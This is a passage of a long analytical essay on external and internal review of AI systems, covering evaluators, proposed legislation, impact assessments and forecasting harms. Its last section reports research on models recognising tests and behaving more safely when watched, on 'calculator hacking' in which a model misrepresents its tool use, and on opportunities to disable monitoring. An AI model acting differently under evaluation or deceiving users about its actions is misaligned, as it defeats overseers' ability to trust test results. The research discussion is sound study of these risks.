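OpenAI applies the framework it wrote for SB 53 and the European code to models it has deployed externally. It applies the framework to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will evade human oversight. A regulator who relies on the framework may therefore learn little about other risks posed by a model that only OpenAI's staff use.

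### Evaluators who work inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has much the same access to a company's systems, documents and staff as an employee. This access addresses a common weakness of outside testing, which is that testers get only a finished model and a few days. An evaluator who has spent months at the company can find out which tests it ran but left out of the system card, and can ask a junior engineer why.

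Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such evaluators in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its competitors, and by November had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline will probably increase the number of auditors faster than the number of people qualified to do the work.

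### Amodei's five principles

In late November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises what they would require:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins, disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators.
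2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private firms they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access would check that a company's safety practices work as it describes them. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside banks.
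4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would hold back models that reached capability thresholds without matching safety and security. Amodei now prefers this to a limit on computing power, because it rewards developers for making models safer.

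These principles come closer than SB 53 to what supporters of safety cases want, because a developer would have to satisfy someone with the authority to refuse. Parekh describes the government's powers under them as close to a licence to train. The principles would also cover the internal models that OpenAI's framework mostly leaves out.

OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal within hours. It calls for shared limits on AI capability that would rise only as developers proved that their safeguards work, which also puts the burden of proof on the developer. But as Parekh notes, the proposal includes no role for government and no means of enforcement, so it is unclear who would decide whether a safeguard had been proved to work.

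Critics ask why the head of a leading AI company should help write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could benefit the company in the lead. In Amodei's defence, his November plan would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that followed the rules could still be sued. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to propose either provision.

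People who do not run AI companies have now put versions of the idea before Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe three federal bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

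### The industry's own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Citing a report by The Information, Stan writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

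The companies based the plan on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they are going ahead without it. They have not said what enforcement powers the new body would have, and the plan so far lacks the penalties that make brokers fear FINRA.

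Shared standards could still be useful, because companies that use the same tests and report incidents in the same format are easier to compare, and a regulator could later adopt the standards. Certifying auditors is more worrying. If the three companies control the body that decides who may audit them, they can exclude a reviewer who is too strict. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the same question of who chooses the watchdogs.

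### The Nimrod inquiry

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the Ministry of Defence on the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft it manufactured. Soon afterwards, in September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

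*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Most of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and they treated the work as documenting this. BAE Systems left a large share of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the outside firm that was supposed to act as independent adviser, accepted the work when it should not have.

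Nimrod is an awkward example for supporters of safety cases because the project had both a written argument and an independent adviser. An AI company could easily make the same assumption, that its chatbot is safe because hundreds of millions of people already use it without disaster.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted them to be shorter, understandable and written by people who knew the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion. Defenders of safety cases can add that the written record helped the inquiry establish who had overlooked what. Without one, investigators would have to reconstruct the reasoning from emails and memories.

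OpenAI's dissent report is a more direct remedy, since it gives someone the job of proving the argument wrong. It will work only if that person has enough time and doesn't depend on the training team's goodwill for promotion. A company could test this by occasionally planting a serious error in a safety case and recording how often the reviewers find it, as the hospital did with its planted scans. If they find two errors out of ten, the company should put little trust in their approval.

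### Reviewers who depend on the company

An outside evaluator needs access to the model and usually needs someone to pay for the work. If the developer controls both, it can punish a harsh report without mentioning it, by giving the next contract to another evaluator. There are perhaps three or four large laboratories to work for, so an evaluator that loses one may lose a quarter of its income.

Outside evaluators' access can be as insecure as their pay. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. The three deny wrongdoing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni expressed concern that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with the evaluator METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. They urged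 OpenAI to keep the promise Altman made in September. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, goes further and treats the firings as evidence of the dangers of self-policing. The letter gives only one side of the dispute about why the three lost their jobs. But access is insecure even if OpenAI keeps the promise, because the company made it voluntarily and can withdraw it.

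The usual reply is to take these decisions away from the company. A regulator could collect a fee from every frontier developer, assign evaluators itself and give them a legal right of access. Amodei's proposal for government agencies or licensed firms to do the testing would go part of the way, though much depends on who pays the licensed firms and who chooses among them. Anthropic's trust is a more modest version that needs no new law. The company still proposes the reviewers but cannot appoint them alone. Evaluators can also protect themselves by insisting on a contract that lets them publish their conclusions and disclose any access the company refused.

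None of this creates more experts. Of the people who contributed to Carnegie's report on SB 53, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's emergency services agency. These moves are not improper, and a rule that excluded everyone with ties to a laboratory would exclude many of the people who understand the models. But a reviewer who may want a job at a company next year has a reason to soften any criticism of it. Barring reviewers from joining a company for, say, two years after they review it would help, provided they are paid well enough to accept the restriction.

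## The case that review fails without power behind it

Sceptics accept that questionnaires, capability tests, staged releases and safety cases can reveal problems. They doubt that this helps much while the company that built a system decides what counts as a problem, and while the employees who find one have no authority to stop the launch. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about security got an answer, but the testing went ahead. Sceptics therefore want reformers to settle who can refuse a launch before improving the forms and tests.

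### How a measure drifts away from the harm

Much of the theory behind this view comes from Data & Society, a research institute in New York. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that assessors construct a system's impacts. The effects are real, but they become "impacts" that an institution can act on only after assessors decide which ones to count, how to measure them and who has to answer for them.

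Assessors can sensibly measure something other than the harm itself, such as pollution in a river that makes people ill. This becomes a problem when the measure suits the organisation better than the people affected. Companies already have software that calculates error rates, so they tend to report those. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) gives the example of a hiring algorithm, where the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job. Suppose, with invented figures, that the algorithm wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 qualified men and 200 of 1,000 qualified women. The company could close the gap by making the algorithm wrongly reject 200 of the men too. The recorded impact would fall to zero, but 400 people would unfairly miss out on a job instead of 300.

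Metcalf and colleagues discuss Facebook's 2018 human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar. Critics had accused the platform of playing a key part in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants Facebook hired worked through the accepted list of human rights. Under the right to security, for example, they recorded that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. They mentioned genocide twice, both times in connection with something helpful Facebook had done or could do, and left out the refugee crisis. Facebook did remove accounts linked to Myanmar's military, partly because of the assessment and partly because of public pressure. But the assessment came after the violence, and Facebook chose which findings to act on.

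Sceptics use the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A company that commissions its own assessment is both the party explaining and the forum. Data & Society therefore argues that voluntary audits are useful but do not amount to accountability. Such a company may also come to define what the law requires, which the scholars Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh call "legal endogeneity". If a statute demands an "adequate" assessment and every firm fills in the same two-page form, a judge may eventually accept the form as adequate.

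No one can prove that an assessment is complete, because the only way to look for harms it missed is to carry out another one. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress" and think it ends only when people with different kinds of knowledge, including those the system affects, agree that the assessors have counted enough harms.

The theory gives good reason to be cautious about measures, but it does not show that companies choose worse measures than regulators do, since every assessor has to leave something out. The argument for outside power depends on the further claim that companies leave out what would be expensive to fix.

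### San José's street cameras

A project in San José, California, looks very different when described by its possible harms rather than by what it measures. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether software could automatically enforce a 72-hour parking limit. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that the city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove periodically through one district. Companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

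The Star's *This US city is using AI to detect homeless camps* (2024) reports that the software identified lived-in recreational vehicles with about 70% accuracy, but lived-in cars with only 10% to 15%. A city official said the aim was to know where to send outreach teams, and that his department was not sharing information with the police during the pilot. The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 97% accuracy for potholes. An engineer with these figures would see an ordinary engineering problem and conclude that the software detected potholes well but needed work on lived-in cars.

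Someone who lives in one of those cars might be glad that the software usually misses it. Better detection could bring a housing worker if the city uses the software for outreach, or a tow truck if the city uses it to enforce the parking limit, in which case the owner could lose a home and most of their belongings. Whether raising the detection rate from 15% to 95% would help or hurt this person therefore depends on how the city uses the software, which accuracy figures don't show. Data & Society uses the term "specification dilemma" for the problem that a system can do harm by working exactly as its designers specified, as well as by failing. For example, facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it misidentifies someone, but even accurate facial recognition can frighten people away from a protest.

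### What staff told interviewers

The main evidence about employees comes from three interview studies with fieldwork between 2019 and about 2022. General-purpose chatbots have since transformed the industry, so the studies are best read as a record of that period.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, whose work included making AI products fairer or safer. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. They most often described employers who acted only under outside pressure, especially after disastrous press coverage. Some used this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Their managers mostly judged them on work that brought in revenue, and several volunteers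 struggled to fit their efforts into a performance review. Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several groups called for people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that other considerations could not override.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, most of them with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly to these staff, and the obstacles had little to do with hostility. Managers had launch dates to meet and did not want late objections. Teams worked towards numerical targets, and ethics staff struggled to prove that a harm they wanted to prevent would have cost money. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships on which the staff relied, and one intern had three bosses in three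 months. A director at another company, whose algorithms academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias, said he had never needed its fairness team because such issues rarely surfaced at a well-managed firm.

Ethics staff without authority had to persuade people, and some suffered for it. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to become the whistleblower, with no protection, if something went wrong near a launch. Many interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure.

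In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied software engineers generally, collecting 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewing 21 of the respondents. An engineer's chance of getting a concern addressed depended largely on how much of the business it called into question. When one engineer reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated at once and fixed it. He later objected to a feature that rounded off the map coordinates of houses, which could have wrongly denied people insurance, and proposed adding "maybe" as a third answer for houses near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An engineer at a payday lender did not raise his concern because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

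Even well-paid engineers often felt unable to refuse. Some had families to support, and some were on work visas and would have to leave the country unless they quickly found another job. A resignation occasionally ended a project when the engineer was hard to replace, but in other cases the company hired someone else. Only one interviewee mentioned forming a union, and he had tried to organise alone.

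We can't tell from these three studies how often concerns fail. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, and Rakova and colleagues found interviewees partly through other interviewees, so both samples may contain too many frustrated people. Ali and colleagues may also have missed some frustrated people, because many of those they approached declined, some citing confidentiality agreements.

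More recent evidence is limited but supports the same conclusion. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a Norwegian paper based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most would turn a blind eye if put in a compromising position. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson and colleagues write that the profession still frequently relies on individual initiative, which they consider unsustainable without institutional support, though they cite earlier research for this. Having a dedicated team does not guarantee that support. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) notes that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams, explaining that product teams now did this work.

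Safety review has gained formal power at some frontier laboratories. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 let a head of safety veto a training run, which is close to what participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop wanted, at least for one senior executive. But employees considering raising a concern will have noticed that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whatever the reasons.

### Assessments led by the people affected

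Data & Society's remedy is to give the people a system will affect a larger role in assessing it. Its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, launched in May 2023, tried this in three pilots and then turned the method into a guide for city agencies, non-profits and companies. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, recommends starting while the project is still an idea. Staff first identify community organisations whose members the system is likely to affect, then hold two sessions with each. The first is a 90-minute introduction to AI. In the second, staff briefly present the system, then participants discuss their hopes and worries for an hour. The agency provides gift cards, interpreters and childcare, and pays the host organisation. The agency then writes a report, which the toolkit recommends publishing.

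The method can expose a false assumption, such as the belief that people living in cars will welcome being found, but it does not measure the size of any effect. It suits an agency without a large technical team.

One pilot concerned Zuzi, a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Kwanele and Mozilla* (2025) describes workshops that the lab ran with the organisation Kwanele, the Mozilla Foundation and the University of Texas at Austin, which prioritised participants with direct experience of such violence. The risks included false information and survivors relying on the chatbot when help in person would be better. Participants also warned that a conversation could retraumatise survivors. According to the BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy*, Zuzi's creator began the work after someone killed her 19-year-old relative,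 who was nine months pregnant. The chatbot is now part of a free app called Grit.

One concern in another pilot, with a wellness company in San Francisco, was that users would become dependent on a chatbot. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that participants in all three pilots worried about sensitive data and surveillance and asked whether automation was appropriate at all. They did not need technical expertise to raise these concerns. Of the three systems, the lab's summary describes only San José's cameras as having changed.

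In San José, many of the residents who took part worked for immigrant rights, and the city separately contacted organisations that represent homeless people. Participants asked whether the city would use the software to punish people or to help them, and pointed to high rents and long waiting lists for shelters. While the assessment was under way, The Guardian ran a front-page story about the project that caused an outcry. The city then dropped its plans to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and refocused the project on road safety.

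Young and Kneese, who write about their own lab's assessment, credit the newspaper more than the assessment for prompting the change. Their account is believable because it counts against their own method. But the assessment did contribute, because it had shown that road safety was a priority for residents, which gave the city an alternative. The city had also planned to use residents' comments before deciding on wider use, and it might have dropped the vehicle detection anyway. San José has kept consulting the public. Lizzette Arias, of the organisation US Ignite, describes online events, street festivals and surveys, with questions that include what the software should look for.

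Young and Kneese now advise assessors to report directly to senior decision-makers, hold some sessions in public and work with journalists. They acknowledge that working with journalists is awkward, because assessors usually need the developer's cooperation to see the system, and a developer that expects a critical newspaper story may not give them access.

### Can staff manage without formal power?

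Defenders of internal review can point to changes that staff won by persuasion. One researcher in Widder and colleagues' study was worried about software that would identify people from their faces. He told managers the team was too small to build it, and steered the project to the easier and less intrusive task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. Another refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software and dared his manager to fire him, and management reconsidered the update. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that teams often accepted suggestions made at the design stage. One staff member avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. At some of the organisations Rakova and colleagues studied, volunteers investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release, and their results persuaded the employer to create a full-time team.

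A company that wants more of these successes should bring in its reviewers earlier. But in most of them, the safer choice was also cheap or good for the product. Persuasion is least likely to work when safety costs the company money, which is when a veto would matter most.

### What outsiders can and cannot judge

Outside reviewers often lack power too. Metcalf and colleagues concede that independent auditors usually cannot see a system's design or order changes, while regulators lack close contact with the communities affected. Organisations can also ignore the auditors they hire. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not carried out.

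For ordinary harms, a lack of technical knowledge is a smaller obstacle than defenders of expert review tend to assume. A resident doesn't have to understand image recognition to know what happens after a tow truck arrives. The obstacle is much greater for severe risks. People at a neighbourhood meeting cannot judge whether a model would help an amateur grow a pathogen, and specialists could not safely explain the details to them. A pandemic could affect everyone, so it is also unclear whom to invite. The public could reasonably have a say in how much risk is acceptable, but it would have to rely on experts to estimate the risk.

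Participation can also become a formality. Watkins and colleagues warn that taking part in an assessment does not make anyone accountable to the participants. They cite research on the World Bank's use of environmental assessments to make damaging development projects look green. An agency could follow every step of the toolkit, give participants their gift cards and then launch the system unchanged, with a report as evidence of consultation. Data & Society accepts that its own kind of assessment may become symbolic without outside pressure or a duty to act on the findings.

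It is also unclear who counts as the community. San José started looking for lived-in vehicles partly because residents make thousands of calls a year about vehicles that seem abandoned. Those callers are affected too, and many probably want the vehicles gone. The lab has good reason to focus on the people with the most to lose, who are rarely the callers. But consultation cannot settle a conflict between two groups of residents, so someone with authority still has to decide.

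### Power from the law

The law can give reviewers authority. Metcalf and colleagues point out that in the United States, officials can require developers to change projects that would do outsized damage to the environment. The federal bills that would let the government block dangerous AI models would create a similar power. But such powers depend on politics, as Colorado showed when it repealed its annual assessments.

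Researchers disagree about how precise such a law should be. Edelman and Talesh's work suggests that a vague statute lets companies decide what compliance means. But Rakova and colleagues cite a study of corporate privacy by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that ambiguity could strengthen a company's privacy staff, because executives who did not know exactly what regulators would accept had to rely on their specialists' judgement. Both effects are plausible, but vagueness probably helps the specialists only while executives fear the regulator, since a company that expects no penalty has little reason to consult them.

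A city buying software can act without waiting for a statute. Before the first session with residents, the council could promise to publish their findings and hold a public vote on whether the project goes ahead.

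## Can harmful effects be foreseen before release?

Early assessment depends on people foreseeing harms before the system exists. Capability tests examine a finished model, but someone still has to guess which dangers to test for. Supporters of staged release expect people to miss many harms, so they rely on noticing harms and reversing them. This still takes a little foresight, because someone must decide what to monitor and which settings to keep out of the early stages.

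Assessors know least about a system when it is easiest to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

AI eases Collingridge's dilemma in one respect, because a developer can adjust a hosted model overnight. But people come to depend on a system in ways that a software update cannot reverse. A hospital that has let half its radiologists go cannot quickly rehire them if its cancer detector turns out to miss tumours. Collingridge's claim about prediction is empirical, so researchers can test it, at least for particular kinds of effect.

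### Two experiments on foresight

In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without privacy expertise could foresee the privacy harms of a product that existed only as a short description. They gave 24 practitioners who design or develop consumer AI products a description of either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that lets users describe in ordinary words who should see a post (for example, friends in music groups but not relatives). Participants had 25 minutes to describe three risks, chosen from a list of twelve types, and 15 minutes to propose remedies.

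All the participants used a tool called Privy, which prompts users to describe the product's uses and misuses, the data it needs and the people it might affect. Half, chosen at random, used a worksheet version. The rest used a version in which a language model generated possible misuses and risks, along with questions to prompt ideas for remedies. Thirteen privacy experts, who didn't know which version each participant had used, then rated their agreement with statements about the results from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

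| Statement | Average rating, worksheet | Average rating, language model |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| The plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

Some participants thought of harms that a product team could easily miss. One suggested that managers might use the meeting assistant to judge how engaged their staff were. Another pointed out that the social media feature might show a post to relatives the user had excluded.

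Participants were worse at proposing remedies. They thought their plans would work for 78% of the risks, but the experts rated the plans' effectiveness at 3.86 on average, just short of "slightly agree". Participants also found the two versions about equally useful, although the experts saw a clear difference in quality. A team's satisfaction with its assessment is therefore a poor guide to the assessment's quality.

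Everyone in the experiment used some version of Privy, so the experiment cannot show how much the worksheet helped. Participants with the language model could also adopt risks it had written, so their higher ratings partly reflect the model's output rather than their own foresight. This hardly matters if a company only wants a good list of risks, but it matters more if the company hopes its staff will notice the next problem themselves.

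Companies often have teams assess AI systems. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied this group work in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, running 15 workshops with 82 people. They used the first five to design an AI assistant for brainstorming. In the other ten, with 54 people, they compared teams that had the assistant with teams that did not. Each team considered either a chatbot companion for emotional support or a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant.

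Some teams discussed the product freely. Others used a Futures Wheel, in which a team asks what would happen if the product became common, then what would follow from each answer. The rest used Empathy Mapping, in which a team imagines what one affected person would see, think and feel. Afterwards, five raters scored every benefit, risk and remedy on qualities such as plausibility and likelihood. The raters came from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI frequently.

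For the chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. The raters found the assisted teams' risks more plausible, scoring them 3.86 out of 5 compared with 3.56. For the kidney system, the assistant made little difference. Teams with it listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42, with plausibility scores of 3.70 and 3.65.

Govers and colleagues conclude that AI assistance amplifies the expertise participants already have. Most people can imagine a lonely person talking to a chatbot, but few know how hospitals allocate kidneys. If they are right, AI assistance is weakest for specialised medical systems, where an overlooked harm could kill someone. But each of the ten workshops had a single team working with a different combination of product, method and assistance, so some of the differences may be due to who was on each team.

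Govers and colleagues also noticed that people's own ideas were more often about long-term effects and whole systems, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could do. Staged release is most likely to miss slow social effects, so a team would be unwise to leave predicting them to software. Most of these teams didn't, since fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI.

The assisted teams that considered the chatbot also ended up less anxious, more confident in their ability to assess risks, and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend. This is a good result only if their assessments were accurate, which the experiment did not measure.

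Neither experiment could measure accuracy, because nobody launched the products. The raters judged whether each listed harm was plausible, but a list of plausible harms can still omit the ones that occur. For example, raters might find 18 of a team's 20 listed harms plausible. If five harms occurred over the next year and only two were on the list, the team would have foreseen 40% of the harms that occurred, even though raters found 90% of its list plausible.

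Judging a team's predictions by later events is hard, because a harm that the team predicted and then prevented will look like a mistaken prediction. A fair check therefore has to record what the team did about each harm it predicted.

### Checking predictions against later events

Several design tools already use records of real incidents, as prompts rather than as a check. *RiskLens* (2026) describes one called Farsight, which finds reports of past incidents involving products similar to the one a designer is working on. This should help a company avoid repeating someone else's mistake, but it is less useful for harms that have no precedent.

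*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' risk warnings with later AI incidents. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must tell investors about important risks, including those from AI. The researchers took 1,901 AI incidents from public databases and looked up what the companies involved had said in their filings before and after each one. They sorted both incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk. In 45% of the incidents, a company involved had already warned of that type of risk. In another 5%, the warning came only afterwards, and in the remaining half, neither filing mentioned it.

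The 45% figure does not measure how many harms companies foresee, because a company has to disclose only what might matter to an investor. A company that gave no warning may have foreseen the harm but expected it to cost the company nothing. Consistent with this, companies had warned of 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but of only 1% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Many warnings are also too vague to give an engineer anything specific to fix. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

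Tesla had warned of the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, mainly because its filings already mentioned accidents involving its driver-assistance features. A company can evidently foresee a type of harm for years without preventing it.

Developers and researchers often seem to overlook misuse. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers report with 869 recorded incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues summarise it as showing that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. A practitioner who tried an early version of Privy may have given part of the reason: "don't really like assuming our user doing something pretty bad".

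The best evidence that useful prediction is possible comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations from which software had removed identifying details, deleted the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used, to forecast how often each would occur after launch. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

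Across three releases, the forecast rates correlated strongly with the actual rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that caused trouble before, covers only some of the 20 categories. In those categories, the usual test was right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method.

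The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecast can correlate well just by getting roughly right which are common and which are rare. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce.

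They also found that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

The method also depends on earlier use. OpenAI can forecast how GPT-5.4 will answer because it already knows what millions of people ask its models, information it would lack for a new kind of product. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore mildest for later versions of a familiar product. The graders, like monitoring software, record what the model does, not what happens to people afterwards.

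### Tests that leave out the setting

Even an accurate test of a model may be a poor guide to its effects in a particular workplace. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to help it hire controllers, the staff who run rail operations. The software ranks applicants, and a chatbot answers the recruiters' questions about them.

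Studying software that ranks job applicants isn't enough to predict how much harm its errors will do, because that also depends on how recruiters use the ranking. An ordinary test would measure how well the ranking matches some standard of a good applicant, but not how far down the list recruiters will read. If 400 people apply and recruiters in a hurry stop at number 30, a small error that moves someone from 25th to 35th place leaves that person with no chance of the job. The same error would do little harm if the recruiters read all 400 applications, as they might with more time.

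In context specification, evaluators ask the people who will use a system, are responsible for it or are affected by its results what matters to them before choosing any tests. A manager at a rail operator might ask whether recruitment software saves time or creates more work, and whether recruiters will lose skills by relying on it. The evaluators turn each worry into something they can define and observe. They also work out how the software could cause the effect, and whether they can study it from the software's outputs or only by watching people use it.

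Holmes and colleagues give an argument and an illustration but did not test the procedure in an experiment, so it is unknown whether it leads to better predictions. Their reasoning is sound, though, and it favours assessment by the deployer, who can visit the recruiters' office, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model cannot visit every employer that might use it. The procedure also cannot answer some questions until the system is in use, so the operator has reason to try the software in one region before adopting it everywhere.

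### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This adds a difficulty that Collingridge did not have to consider. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models can use this ability to hide other abilities or to seem safer and more cooperative than they are.

Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. For every kind of traditional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

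When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This does not show that the model behaved better as a result, because a model could suspect a test and still act as it would otherwise.

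Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. If a model recognises a test, good results may therefore overstate its safety.

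It is unclear how much evaluation awareness changes the behaviour of the newest models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes an automated audit that looks for signs of this awareness inside the model. In 43% of the transcripts, the auditors linked it to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hardly estimates how far these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because it would be harmless if a model wrote tidier code when it suspected a test, but alarming if that suspicion was its only reason for not stealing a password. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

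When a model can recognise that it is being tested, capability tests are less compromised than tests of behaviour. A model that detects a virology test can hide its ability, but it still needs knowledge of virology to answer correctly. In a behaviour test, a model that would otherwise misbehave can behave well for as long as it detects signs of a test.

Testers can make their tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this, the signs that a model was aware of being tested were much closer to those in ordinary use. But ordinary conversations seldom give a model the opportunity to disable its own monitoring. Testers have to stage that opportunity, and a capable model may find it suspicious. A developer can learn more about this kind of misbehaviour from closely monitored internal use, which is a good argument for making the first stage of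 a staged release slow.

### Unforeseen harms and overruled warnings

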